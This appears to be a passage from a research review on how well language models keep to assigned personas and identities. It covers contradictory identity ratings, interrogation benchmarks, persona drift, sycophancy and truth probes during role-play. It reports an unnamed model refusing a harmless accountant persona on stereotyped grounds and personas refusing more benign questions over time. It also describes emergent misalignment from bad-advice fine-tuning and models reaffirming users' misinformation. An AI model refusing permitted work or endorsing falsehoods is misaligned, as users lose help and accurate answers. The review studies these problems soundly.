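Chu and colleagues acknowledge that their method may struggle with identities that contain real contradictions. They sorted about 400 errors by type, and in 12.5% of them the model had reduced a persona with conflicting views to a single consistent one. They suspect that training for consistency may cause this by penalising contradictions that were true to the person.

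### The accountant with no education

A model may also decline to play an unusual persona. In *The Chameleon's Limit*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 2,000 profiles by combining values of 26 attributes, such as age, occupation and personality. They removed 856 that were incomplete or inconsistent, including a five-year-old accountant, but kept rare but real combinations, such as a neurotic, disagreeable accountant. They then asked eight models to introduce themselves as the remaining 1,144 people.

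One model refused to play an accountant because the profile contained "contradictory elements". Its response said that having no education conflicts with the job, and that high neuroticism with low agreeableness might not suit "a stable accounting career". Xiao and colleagues read this as stereotyping, since the model had treated a belief about which personalities suit which jobs as a rule of logic.

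The researchers are right about the personality traits, but the objection about education is more reasonable. Someone with no schooling could perhaps learn bookkeeping from a relative, so the profile isn't logically impossible. But it is far less plausible than a bad-tempered accountant, and arguably no more plausible than some of the profiles the researchers removed. A helpful model could have asked about the discrepancy or supplied a backstory to explain it.

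Xiao and colleagues don't identify the model that refused or say how often such refusals happened, so the example shows only that they can occur. HER-32B, a model trained for role-play, refused for a different reason. It sometimes declined to play people with intellectual disabilities, citing policies against demeaning portrayals.

### Identities with planted contradictions

The most detailed evidence on impossible descriptions comes from a June 2026 experiment on what models take themselves to be. A language model could identify with its weights (the numbers fixed by training), the current conversation, all the conversations running at once, a character that appears across them, a series of model versions, or a lasting pattern of commitments and relationships.

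The experiment extended an earlier one in *The Artificial Self*. There, a system prompt gave each model one identity, and the model rated how much it would like to switch to each of several others. One option was a description of the weights identity with contradictory statements added, and models clearly liked it least. The paper suggested that a language model implicitly models whatever process produces a text, and that a coherent identity makes this easier.

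That design included only one contradictory identity and offered its coherent twin among the other options, so comparing the two might have made the contradictions unusually easy to spot. The follow-up therefore used contradictory versions of all six identities and never showed a model both versions of the same one. For instance, the character identity placed the model at a "middle layer" between its basic abilities and its surface behaviour, and the contradictory version added that "no such middle layer obtains".

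Each trial offered six of these twelve descriptions and a minimal one, which said little more than that the model was an AI assistant. There were twelve such sets. In six sets, only one of the six identities was coherent, and in the other six sets, three were. GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, Grok 4.3, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Opus 4.6 each started from each of the seven identities in every set ten times, for a total of 4,200 trials (5 × 12 × 7 × 10). In each trial, the model rated all seven identities, including the one it already had, from 1 (strong dislike of a switch) to 5 (strong preference for it). This produced 29,400 ratings.

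Every coherent identity scored higher on average than its contradictory twin in all five models, even when the experimenter left out the models' ratings of their own assigned identities. So the lower ratings for contradictory identities don't depend on the models seeing the two versions side by side. Other factors also affected the ratings, because the contradictory character identity scored higher overall than the coherent identity based on all running conversations.

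Yet models rated a contradictory identity much higher when it was the one assigned to them. The sets included 48 combinations of an assigned contradictory identity and a list of options. The assigned identity received the highest average rating in 36 of them and the second highest in the other 12. If neither the assignment nor the content affected the ratings, it would have come first in about seven.

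### How the five models differed

The figure of 36 out of 48 pools all five models, and two of them account for much of it. GPT-4o and Grok 4.3 rated their assigned contradictory identity highest in every combination. If these two rated it 1.5 points above some alternative, the other three models would have to prefer the alternative by more than one point on average to reverse the pooled result. GPT-5.2 and the two Claude models rated their own contradictory identity highest much less often, though still in a fair number of cases.

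Another language model searched GPT-4o's 840 answers and found that only 63 (7.5%) explicitly mentioned a contradiction. GPT-4o still rated contradictory identities lower than coherent ones, so the contradictions affected its scores more often than its explanations. Lee and colleagues found a similar gap when they gave models two opposed personas. The replies often favoured one persona without mentioning the conflict.

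Grok 4.3 was good at finding contradictions in the other options but almost never found any in its own. In one trial it criticised two identities for contradicting themselves, then gave its own contradictory identity the top score and described it as having "no contradictions".

GPT-5.2 seldom referred to its assigned identity, and when it wrote about itself, it usually seemed to mean its default assistant persona. It was the only model that rated the minimal description highest. Even so, being assigned a contradictory identity raised its rating of that identity by about as much as it did for the Claude models.

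Claude Opus 4.1 often noticed contradictions in several options and gave nearly all the options low scores, sometimes including a coherent one. At other times it criticized the contradictions in the other options but missed those in its own description. Claude Opus 4.6 usually noticed the contradictions in its own description too. In some trials it then rejected the identity. In others it defended the contradictions as "productive" or ignored the contradictory sentences because it thought they were probably a test.

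Opus 4.6's rating of the same text varied across three of its published answers. It gave the contradictory character identity a 5 when that was its assigned identity. When its assigned identity was the contradictory one based on the current conversation, it gave the character identity a 2 in one trial and a 4 in another. The lists of options differed, so the ratings aren't strictly comparable, but a two-point difference between trials with the same assigned identity shows why the averages need error bars, which the experiment lacks.

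### Three levels of handling a contradiction

The experimenter proposed that models handle contradictory identities at one of three levels, depending partly on their ability. At the first, a model accepts the identity without noticing the contradiction, as GPT-4o mostly did. At the second, it reflects on the identity but only to confirm it, as Grok 4.3 did. At the third, it can't avoid noticing the contradiction and has to find a way to accommodate it, as Opus 4.6 did.

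The two comparisons between models from the same company fit part of this account. GPT-5.2 detected contradictions more reliably than GPT-4o, and Opus 4.6 detected them in its own identity more reliably than Opus 4.1. But the models representing the three levels come from three companies, so differences in training could explain the differences in style. Much of Grok 4.3's and GPT-5.2's reasoning was also probably hidden, which makes their visible explanations hard to compare with those of the Claude models.

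The levels fit individual answers better than whole models. Opus 4.1 sometimes answered like Grok and sometimes like Opus 4.6. GPT-5.2 is harder to classify because it regularly detected contradictions but didn't seem to struggle with them. In one trial, it said it would judge the options partly on internal coherence, then gave the top score to both its own contradictory identity and the minimal description.

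The experimenter also found no case in which Opus 4.6 elaborately defended a contradictory identity it hadn't been assigned. The trial in which it gave the character identity a 4 comes fairly close. Opus 4.6 pointed out the contradictions, but wrote that the idea of being a character still matched its sense of its own consistency.

Some of those defences are also stronger than they look, because not every planted statement was a true contradiction. A being can feel solidarity with others and still call them strangers, which is a tension like the neurotic accountant's. A middle layer that both exists and doesn't exist is a true contradiction, like the only child with two sisters. Opus 4.6 drew this distinction itself in the trial where it gave the character identity a 2, describing the identity's statements as outright contradictions and not productive tensions.

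A simpler explanation for many of the high ratings is that models prefer whatever identity their system prompt assigns. The prompt acts as an instruction, and a model that follows it will tend to speak well of that identity. When Grok 4.3 was assigned the minimal description, it rated that description 5 because it matched the system prompt exactly, and there was no contradiction to rationalise in that case. The mixture formula also predicts this preference, since a prompt that describes a character adds weight to speakers who accept the description. Such speakers are possible even when the description contradicts itself, because a speaker can be confused about what it is.

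The ratings could help separate these explanations. Each identity's bonus is the score it receives when it is the model's own, minus its average score when the model has a different identity. If the bonus is about the same for coherent and contradictory identities, a general preference for the current prompt would be enough to explain it. A larger bonus for contradictory identities would suggest that models rate contradictions more leniently in their own identity. The experimenter calculated the bonus only for contradictory identities. The comparison would also need care because coherent identities start with higher scores and have less room to rise on a five-point scale.

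The follow-up offers some evidence that the earlier experiment exaggerated the models' dislike of contradictions. GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6 gave the contradictory weights identity the lowest possible score in the earlier test, but scored it slightly higher in the follow-up, where its coherent version was absent. But the new lists also contained many other contradictory options, which may have made this one look less bad. A direct test would add or remove only the coherent version and keep the rest of the list the same.

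All these scores are self-reports about a hypothetical switch, so a high rating doesn't show that a model would keep the identity through a long conversation, or that the identity would affect its answers on other topics.

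## Personas under interrogation and in long conversations

A model can fail to maintain a persona even when nothing in the prompt conflicts. A model playing a retired librarian may later mention the school where it works, or a model may start a conversation as a vampire and finish it as a helpful assistant. These failures are the baseline for tests with conflicting personas. In this section, coherence means that the facts a model asserts in character can all be true at once, and that its behaviour still matches the character later in the conversation.

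### An interrogation in fifty questions

A declassified CIA report on the Hungarian secret police describes three ways to expose a false identity. The interrogator asks linked questions about the suspect's life, confronts the suspect with outside facts, and asks for the same story again. *PICON* (Kim, Im et al., 2026) turns these methods into an automated test for personas that stand in for human research subjects.

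GPT-5, as the interviewer, first asks ten questions on topics such as age, work and children, then 40 more that build on the persona's answers. A persona that claims to teach at a university may have to give the exact code of a course it taught. GPT-5.1 picks out claims that a web search can check, and the interviewer asks the persona to confirm that the search found the right course or place. At the end, the interviewer repeats the first ten questions.

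A model can answer independent questions by looking up each answer in its profile, but linked questions make it reason from what it has already said. They can expose contradictions that appear only when three or more answers are combined. For example, one persona named its spouse, later mentioned that a person of that name had died in 2004, and then gave 2018 as the date of its wedding.

Gemini 2.5 Flash scores the transcript for three kinds of consistency. Internal consistency is

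IC = 2CN / (C + N).

C, or cooperativeness, is the share of questions that get a substantive answer. N is the share of turns after the first substantive answer that don't contradict anything the persona said earlier. The formula takes the harmonic mean of C and N, which stays close to the lower of the two. External consistency uses the same formula to combine the share of turns containing a checkable claim with the rate at which confirmed claims are not refuted. Retest consistency is the share of repeated questions that get the same answer.

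Suppose a persona replies "I'd rather not say" to 45 of 50 questions and answers the other five without contradicting itself, so N is 1 and C is 0.1. The arithmetic mean is 0.55, but the harmonic mean is 0.18. A persona that answers 45 questions and contradicts itself in a tenth of its turns scores 0.9. It scores higher despite making more mistakes because it gives the interviewer more answers to test.

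Kim and colleagues interviewed 63 people and ten personas from each of eight systems. Five of the systems (Nemotron, Human Simulacra, DeepPersona, Descriptive Persona and Twin 2K 500) gave Gemini 3 Flash a profile or retrieved background. The other three were Character.ai, which is a commercial service, and OpenCharacter and Consistent LLM, which are models trained to play personas.

| Group | C | N | Internal | External | Retest |
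|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.94 |
| Nemotron | 0.71 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.93 |
| Human Simulacra | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| Character.ai | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| DeepPersona | 0.62 | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.43 | 0.89 |
| Descriptive Persona | 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.98 |
| Twin 2K 500 | 0.38 | 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.26 | 0.95 |
| Consistent LLM | 0.20 | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.14 |
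| OpenCharacter | 0.11 | 0.54 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.14 |

No system matched people on all three scores, though Character.ai beat them on external consistency and two other systems beat them on retests. Consistent LLM contradicted itself in only 4% of turns, but its internal consistency score was low because four in five of its replies were evasive or irrelevant.

People led on internal consistency because they answered more of the questions. Five of the eight systems contradicted themselves in fewer turns than people did, but evasive replies raise N because they usually count as turns without a contradiction. A rough correction, dividing contradictions by substantive answers, (1 − N) / C, gives 20% for Consistent LLM, 7% for people, 4% for Nemotron and 3% for DeepPersona. After this correction, four of the five Gemini 3 Flash systems still contradicted themselves less often than people. Kim and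 colleagues have good reason to penalise evasion, since a persona that won't answer is useless as a research subject. But for a baseline for contradictions, it is better to look at N and C separately.

Retests within a conversation should be easy because the earlier answers are still in the context, although people lost points for replies such as "I already answered that". Kim and colleagues also asked the same questions in a fresh conversation. Descriptive Persona's score fell from 0.98 to 0.82 and Twin 2K 500's from 0.95 to 0.79, presumably because the models could no longer copy their earlier answers. If a profile leaves out the number of children, two fresh runs may invent different answers, as Kang and colleagues argued. OpenCharacter's score rose from 0.14 to 0.59, so the long interrogation itself seems to have made its answers less consistent.

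A smaller test used one persona from each system, and the interviewer kept to a single topic. Some personas stopped giving useful answers. Others, including those from Character.ai and Human Simulacra, kept answering but invented details that later contradicted each other. Personas with broader profiles had fewer of these problems. One persona per system is too few for firm conclusions, but the pattern is plausible because a model has to improvise when the profile doesn't cover a question.

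### Which traits a persona fixes

Kim and colleagues left values and personality out of their test because an extravert can enjoy staying at home without contradiction. Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2025) used questionnaires to measure personality in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*. Models rated how well 71 statements, such as "Is talkative", applied to them on a scale from 1 to 5. The main experiments used 23 Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 405 billion parameters. Each model answered the statements in 250 different orders, with random sampling switched off and its earlier answers in the context.

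Changing only the order of the questions changed the models' personality scores. Larger models were more consistent, but even above 400 billion parameters, the standard deviation of answers to the same statement exceeded 0.3 on average. Tosato and colleagues conclude that current models may lack the architectural foundations for consistent behaviour. That number is limited support for the conclusion, because a model that chose 4 in 90% of the orders and 5 in the rest would have a standard deviation of exactly 0.3. The average could still hide a few statements on which the answers vary widely. The human figures in the study describe differences between people, so they can't show how much one person's answers would change if the questions came in another order.

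Reasoning before answering made the ratings more variable in the GPT-OSS, Qwen3, DeepSeek and Claude models. Tosato and colleagues suggest that a model writes a different justification on each run and ends up with a different rating. Reasoning had the opposite effect on GPT-5.4-mini in Gu and Chen's logic test, but different lines of reasoning can lead to the same correct answer on a logic question, and there is probably no correct answer to whether a language model is talkative.

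The results in *Stable Personas* (Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues, 2026) at first seem to show the reverse. The researchers assigned personas with high, moderate or low levels of ADHD (attention deficit hyperactivity disorder) to GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4.1 and three open models (Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-OSS 120B). In 3,473 separate single-turn conversations, the models described a working day and completed a 12-item ADHD self-report questionnaire scored from 0 to 36. The average scores were 29.0 for the high-ADHD persona, 18.5 for the moderate one and 1.2 for the low one, with standard deviations of 2.6, 4.0 and 1.5.

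The researchers report that persona choice accounted for 92% of the variation in these scores. That share is high partly because they compared extremes, so the standard deviations are a better guide to stability. The largest standard deviation, 4.5, came from models with no persona.

That last figure helps reconcile the two studies. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues described ADHD traits in the prompt and then asked about those traits. Tosato and colleagues used a baseline assistant prompt that didn't specify whether the assistant was talkative or moody, so the models had to fill in the answer.

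Reusens, Baesens and Jurgens (2025), in *Are Economists Always More Introverted?*, tested this more directly. They assigned a mood, occupation, personality or political stance to five models from the Llama, Qwen and Ministral families, then compared the traits that appeared in surveys, essays, social media posts and chats. They measured inconsistency as

H = −Σₓ P(x) ln P(x) / ln n,

where P(x) is the share of responses with label x and n is the number of possible labels. H is 0 if every response gets the same label and 1 if the labels are evenly split. A happy persona that sounded happy in 90% of responses and sad in 10% would score 0.47.

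For Llama 3.3 70B, H was 0.07 on mood when the prompt assigned a mood, and 0.40 on politics when it assigned a political stance. When the prompt assigned only a mood, H on politics was 0.79. So a persona mainly makes a model more consistent on the traits it names. Some of the 0.79 comes from neutral responses, which Reusens and colleagues counted as inconsistent, and a question about favourite television programmes can easily be answered without revealing a political stance. The most suitable baseline for tests with two personas is therefore each persona's own consistency on the trait in dispute.

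### Drifting back to the default

A persona that is steady at the start of a conversation may still fade, which researchers call persona drift. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites an early example from 2024, in which Llama 2 70B drifted significantly within eight rounds of talking to itself.

Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, tested personas in dialogues of more than 100 rounds. They had Gemma 3 (4B and 27B), Qwen 3 (4B and 30B), Llama-Nemotron (8B and 49B) and Gemini 2.5 Flash play eight fictional characters, including the vampire Lestat and the computer HAL 9000. In half the dialogues, the user interviewed the character, and in the other half, the user asked for help with ordinary tasks, such as planning a four-day trip to Lyon.

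The researchers cut each dialogue at ten points, from an empty history to the full one, and asked the same test questions after each cut. Any change in the answers therefore had to come from the preceding dialogue. Comparing early replies with late ones would not have separated the effect of the conversation's length from that of its topic.

Fidelity fell in both kinds of dialogue, and fell more when the user brought tasks. The characters' personality scores moved away from those of the fictional originals and towards those of the same model with no persona (the default). Their wording also became more like the default's. At the start, a model playing the conceited hunter Gaston used words such as "Magnificent" that the default did not. By the last round, the number of word patterns that distinguished a persona's replies from the default's had fallen by 41%.

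The personas mostly gave way to the default assistant persona rather than to random behaviour. This could make a model safer, because personas were at first more willing than the default to answer harmful questions, and the difference shrank as the dialogue went on. But personas also started out refusing more harmless questions than the default did, and they refused still more after long interviews, which doesn't fit a simple return to the default. Gemma 3 27B, playing Mary Sibley, eventually declined to explain how to stage a massacre for a television show.

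Larger models lost less fidelity, but even the largest lost some. The dialogues were synthetic and longer than 99.99% of those in a large public collection of ChatGPT conversations, so the final rounds are closer to a stress test than to normal use. A judge model scored most of the replies, and its agreement with one researcher's ratings was good but not excellent (kappa of 0.65).

Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues found that a persona can fade while the model still describes itself the same way. In a second experiment, their seven models held 1,370 conversations of 18 turns with a neutral listener. At three points in each conversation, the model filled in the ADHD questionnaire about itself, and three judge models rated the symptoms visible in the transcript.

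| Persona | Source of score | Turn 6 | Turn 12 | Turn 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High ADHD | Self-report | 28.2 | 28.4 | 28.4 |
| High ADHD | Observers | 17.5 | 15.3 | 14.0 |
| Moderate ADHD | Self-report | 16.8 | 17.1 | 16.8 |
| Moderate ADHD | Observers | 13.2 | 11.7 | 10.8 |

For the high-ADHD persona, the observers' score fell by 5.5 points with GPT-5.1 and by only 1.6 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The self-reports barely moved in any model, so a researcher who relies on them would miss the drift. A model could answer the questionnaire from the persona's description, which was still in the context, regardless of what it had said in the previous 18 turns.

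Each time, the observers rated the whole conversation so far, so the table may understate the fall. If they gave every turn equal weight, the last six turns of the high-ADHD persona would average only about 11.4. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues also offer explanations other than drift: the conversation may have moved to topics where ADHD shows less, the neutral listener may have given the model little reason to elaborate, or the observers may rate longer texts differently. Luz de Araujo and colleagues used fixed test questions, which rule out a change of topic as the explanation for their own results and make those results the stronger evidence of drift.

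The cause of drift is less clear. Under the mixture formula, every plain answer about travel or cooking is evidence that the speaker is an ordinary assistant, which would explain why tasks speed up the decline. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) discusses two other possibilities. The system prompt may carry less weight as the conversation grows, and training that rewards agreeable, socially expected replies may pull a model away from characters who don't behave that way. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) examines cases in which a persona is no longer set at the system level but remains visible in the dialogue, which could help separate the influence of the system prompt from that of the conversation.

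The default persona can drift too. *ContextEcho* (2026) measured this drift in long coding sessions with 23 models from ten organisations. Some drifted almost immediately, others only after tens of steps, and one hardly at all. Neither a model's family nor its level of reasoning was enough to predict how far it drifted. The models mostly changed their tone and how they described themselves, while their answers to factual control questions stayed nearly the same. Lu and colleagues had found that coding kept three open models close to their default persona, but they measured activations, while *ContextEcho* measured behaviour over much longer sessions. A single reminder prompt largely restored the intended tone, so the models could still produce the default persona when prompted.

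### Repeated false claims

Users can also pressure a model by insisting on something false. A University of Arizona study (2026) tested seven models that are now old: DeepSeek-R1, Llama 3 70B, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. When false statements were repeated during a conversation, GPT-3.5 was the most likely to reaffirm misinformation and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the least likely. All seven did worse on obscure topics.

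Some models switched back and forth between accepting and rejecting the same false statement, a behavior the researchers call "reverberation". The senior author, Marvin Slepian, warned that someone using such a model for a critical decision might get either answer by chance.

The switching alone doesn't show that a model's probability of accepting the claim changed, because random sampling produces switches even when that probability is fixed. It is still notable because the models' earlier replies were in the context, and in Camassa and Shiller's experiment a few such replies were often enough to override an instruction.

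GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 corrected every error when the researchers gave them a second chance, so a lack of knowledge doesn't explain all of the models' errors. DeepSeek-R1 ranked as the most persuadable model, but mainly because it tended to answer sarcastically and the researchers couldn't reliably interpret those answers.

In *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) put nine reasoning models under repeated pressure, and most resisted it significantly better than ordinary instruction-tuned models. Misleading suggestions still worked on all nine, while the effect of social pressure varied by model. A model that accepts a user's false claim may still be keeping to an agreeable persona, so these tests measure the stability of its answers more than that of its persona.

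### The model behind the persona

Even when a model stays in persona, some of its output still reflects the underlying model. Roytburg and Ippolito (2026), in *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, separated the model's influence from the persona's by giving the same personas to different models on a simulated social network. The models were gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-32B, GLM-4-32B, Magistral Small and Gemma 4 31B. The personas came from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and each prompt included an agent's name, biography and up to five of its earlier posts.

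Roytburg and Ippolito then trained a simple classifier on the words and letter sequences in 145,090 posts and comments. It identified the model that wrote a text 92% of the time, and 90% of the time when the persona was not in its training data. It identified the persona only 33% of the time. GLM-4, for example, favoured phrases such as "beautifully captures" whichever persona it was playing.

These two percentages aren't directly comparable, because the classifier chose among five models but 43 personas. Guessing would be right 20% of the time for the model and 2.3% for the persona. Relative to guessing, the persona result is better, at 14 times chance. The personas clearly affected the writing, but they didn't hide which model wrote it.

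The researchers also averaged the posts for each combination of model and persona and looked for the most similar other combination. In 92% of cases, it was the same model playing a different persona. This confirms that each model has a recognisable style, but the comparison favours matches by model, because if every model played every persona, each combination would share its model with 42 others and its persona with only four.

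The model also affected how other agents responded. With two models on the network, the choice of model explained 10.2% of the variation in comments per post, and the persona explained 8.6%. With four models, the figures were 31.7% and 5.6%. Posts by gpt-oss-20b attracted the most comments and those by Magistral Small the fewest. Once Roytburg and Ippolito accounted for the content of the posts, the model's identity explained almost no further variation, so the other agents were responding to what the model wrote. The personas all belonged to AI agents on one site, and more contrasting personas might have had a larger effect.

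An experimenter who has one model play the buyer and another play the seller can't tell whether a difference in behavior comes from the persona or the model. The results also suggest that a model's way of writing stays stable across personas, but this is weak evidence of stable beliefs or preferences.

### Are newer assistants less coherent?

The blogger nostalgebraist (2026) argues in *llm assistant personas seem increasingly incoherent (some subjective observations)* that assistant personas have become less coherent in a certain sense even as models have become more capable. This is a personal impression, not a measurement. Older chat models strike nostalgebraist as generic, like someone going through the motions of a conversation. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 seem much more varied and more likely to change direction suddenly, and nostalgebraist sees a similar difference in their personalities.

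*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* describes its writer's earlier argument that post-training never defines the assistant coherently. On this view, the assistant is an underspecified fictional character, and the model fills the gaps with patterns from its training data. If so, more capable models might fill them in more varied ways.

Most of the measured trends run against nostalgebraist's impression. Larger models kept their personas better in Luz de Araujo and colleagues' dialogues and gave steadier answers to Tosato and colleagues' questionnaires. Smolin and Wilder also found that a single underlying belief predicted answers better in more capable models. But the first two results are mainly about size, while nostalgebraist is comparing generations. The finding that reasoning made questionnaire answers more variable gives the impression some support, since newer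 models tend to reason more.

The disagreement may be partly about what counts as coherence. An assistant that gives everyone the same bland answers is predictable and would probably pass a retest, much like the baseline in Elazar and colleagues' study. A model that often changes its approach is harder to predict but need not contradict itself. Researchers could test nostalgebraist's claim by running successive versions of the same model through identical long conversations and scoring variety and contradictions separately. If only variety increased, newer assistants would be less uniform but no less coherent in Kim and colleagues' sense.

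## What a model represents as true while it plays a role

A model playing Charles Darwin in 1882 will say that it knows nothing about DNA. Its answer doesn't show whether it has stopped representing facts about DNA as true or is only withholding them, so researchers examine its activations to find out. In this section, coherence means that the model's internal representation of what is true stays stable across personas. A coherent model that represents a statement as true under its default assistant persona would still do so while playing someone who would deny it.

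Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about whether playing a role changes what a model represents as true. Sturgeon, Africa and Black found that historical personas barely changed the truth scores of Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B (*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, 2026). Lampinen, Li and colleagues found that Gemma 3 27B's scores could reverse within a few exchanges (*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, 2026).

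### Errors that Darwin would have accepted

Sturgeon and colleagues used ten historical figures, including Darwin, Marie Curie and Richard Nixon, and five generic characters, such as a Victorian spiritualist, as personas. A persona prompt changes the topic, vocabulary and length of the context, any of which could shift a truth score, so the researchers compared two groups of statements that are all false today and cover similar topics. Era-believed statements are errors the persona would probably have accepted, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves" for Darwin. Era-false statements are errors the persona would have rejected. If role-play changes only the model's output, the scores of both groups should shift by similar amounts. If the model represents the persona's beliefs as true, the scores of the era-believed statements should move closer to those of true statements.

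The truth probe was a logistic regression trained on 800 true and 800 false statements, which the unmodified model read as plain text. To score a new statement, the researchers put it in a user's message and read the activations at its last token. They induced each persona in four ways:

- a system prompt describing the character's identity, era, style and limits of knowledge;
- up to 32 questions and answers giving biographical facts without naming the person;
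- light fine-tuning on 300 answers written in character;
- Open Character Training, which trains the model to prefer answers that fit a written account of the character's worldview, then trains it on the character's reflections about itself.

For comparison, they tested emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow harmful material makes a model malicious in unrelated conversations. They mainly used models trained on bad medical advice. The Llama version gave misaligned answers to 6% of open-ended questions, up from 0%.

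### The protection gap and the lift

Sturgeon and colleagues report their results on two scales that are easy to confuse. The protection gap is

gap = Δ_EB − Δ_EF,

where Δ_EB is the change in the average score of era-believed statements after the model takes on the persona, and Δ_EF is the same change for era-false statements. At layer 56 of Llama, the gap was +0.86 with a system prompt, +0.46 with 32 biographical facts, +0.93 with light fine-tuning and +0.56 with character training.

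These numbers are in the probe's raw units, and the gap can be positive even when the persona's errors move towards "false". At layer 30, for example, the system prompt lowered the era-believed scores (the persona's own errors) by 0.91 and the era-false scores by 1.88, which gives a gap of +0.97.

The lift uses a calibrated scale. If s is a statement's raw score, and m_F and m_T are the average scores of known false and known true statements, the calibrated score is

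c = (s − m_F) / (m_T − m_F).

The calibrated score c is 0 for a typical falsehood and 1 for a typical truth, and the lift is the change in c. Suppose known falsehoods have an average raw score of −4 and known truths average +6. A statement with a raw score of −0.2 then has a calibrated score of 0.38, and raising its raw score by 0.5 produces a lift of only 0.05.

Those calibrated values match Llama's results after light fine-tuning. The score for false statements believed in the persona's era rose from about 0.38 to 0.43, while statements that were both true and accepted in that era scored 0.86. Even without a persona, these errors scored well above typical falsehoods, perhaps because they are plausible.

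The clearest calibrated figure for a system prompt alone comes from Qwen. Era-believed statements gained only 0.033 relative to era-false ones, and the difference was positive for just nine of the 15 personas. The system prompt changed Qwen's stated identity in 96% of replies, so the small shift doesn't reflect a failure to play the role.

### Standing by a claim

A model that really accepted a persona's errors should also defend them and reason from them. To test this, Sturgeon and colleagues inserted a false claim into the conversation as if the model had made it, then replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In a separate test, they asked a question whose answer depended on the claim. If the claim were about the aether, for example, the question might be whether light could cross empty space.

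| Training | Reported lift, Llama | Reported lift, Qwen | Claims defended, Llama | Claims defended, Qwen | Consistent reasoning, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light fine-tuning | +0.05 | +0.04 | 14% | 17% | 35% |
| Character training | +0.12 | +0.09 | 62% | 42% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | +0.15 | 56% | 43% | 82% |

The lightly fine-tuned Llama personas usually gave up era-believed claims when challenged, but defended 65% of the true claims that people of the era accepted. They often retracted an error while staying in character, so a model can keep speaking as Darwin without holding to his mistakes. Character training made the personas much more stubborn, mainly about era-believed claims. On Llama, they defended 62% of these and 13.5% of era-false claims.

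The lifts in the table warrant more caution than the behavioural results. The two figures for character training appear elsewhere in the paper as calibrated protection gaps, and the Llama figure comes from layer 30, not layer 56. At layer 56, with a probe retrained on each fine-tuned model, the calibrated gap was +0.20 for character training and −0.03 for light fine-tuning, so the order holds when both are compared on the same measure. With the original probe, however, the order reverses on Qwen, at +0.05 for character training and +0.09 for light fine-tuning.

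The probes differ because character training rotates the truth direction, so the original probe may miss part of the change. On Llama, recalibrating the original probe on the trained model raised the gap for character training from +0.04 to +0.39. Sturgeon and colleagues attribute the low figure to calibration. Their evidence suggests that character training causes some internal change, but the measured size of that change depends heavily on the method.

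The emergent misalignment figures come from the two kinds of falsehood that moved most, denials of historical atrocities and praise for people who committed them. Averaged over all 13 categories, including neutral controls, the lift was about 0.11 on Llama and 0.04 on Qwen. The shift in those two categories is still convincing, because it was larger with the original probe and remained larger than the shift from character fine-tuning when both used 7,049 training examples. That comparison used only one character, Ada Lovelace.

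Misaligned models also often defended false claims about neutral subjects, such as capital cities, even though the truth scores of those claims barely changed. How often a model defends false claims therefore doesn't directly measure how far its truth representation has changed.

### Where the first study is weakest

When statements appeared in a chat, the probe separated true from false ones well at layer 56 of Llama (AUROC 0.92) but did no better than chance at layers 24 to 30. Sturgeon and colleagues therefore chose layer 56, though several of their supporting checks use layer 30.

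One of those checks replaced a persona's biographical facts with facts about other personas. On Llama, the right facts produced a gap of +0.88, and the wrong person's facts produced +0.67, about three quarters as much. Encyclopedia-style facts produced about +0.35. According to the main text, the controls do not reproduce the effect. That description fits Qwen better than Llama, because on Qwen the right facts gave +1.18 and the wrong person's facts gave −0.27. A general historical setting may explain much of the Llama result, though the probe may not be reliable at that layer.

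Lightly fine-tuned personas defended about 7% of claims with probe scores one standard deviation below average, and 27% of those one standard deviation above. These scores also came from layer 30, so their link to behaviour may reflect how plausible a claim sounds.

### Factuality scores that change sides

Lampinen and colleagues scored answers in the model's own turn. They gave Gemma 3 27B a yes-or-no question, appended "Yes" in one version and "No" in another, and read the activations at the answer. A probe trained on general questions, such as whether sound can travel through the vacuum of space, gave each answer a factuality score. They then calculated

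margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)],

where φ is the probe's score, q is a question, a⁺ is its factual answer and a⁻ its non-factual one, and the sum runs over all the questions. Suppose the factual answer to one question scores 2 and the other scores −1. The question adds 3 to the margin. If the scores later become −0.5 and 1.5, it adds −2. A negative margin means that the non-factual answers score higher overall.

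The researchers first told the model that it was "opposite day" and showed it two questions with reversed answers. The margin turned negative, and accuracy on general questions fell from 99% to 12%. The probe may have learnt to recognise the answer the model was supposed to give, which is normally the factual one. As a control, they retrained the probe on both ordinary and opposite-day questions, always labelling the answers by what is true in the real world. They used this stricter probe for the main experiments.

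Its scores still inverted in longer conversations. In one, the model discussed its own consciousness, and in another, it described the spiritual power of chakras and eventually called itself a god. The margin became negative for questions about each conversation's topic but stayed positive for general science. Behaviour changed in the same way, with accuracy on the chakra questions falling from 78% to 0% while accuracy on general questions stayed at 95%.

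Lampinen and colleagues took the replies in these conversations from another model and inserted them as though they were Gemma's. They repeated the consciousness conversation with replies Gemma had written and got a similar reversal, so the effect didn't depend on another model's text.

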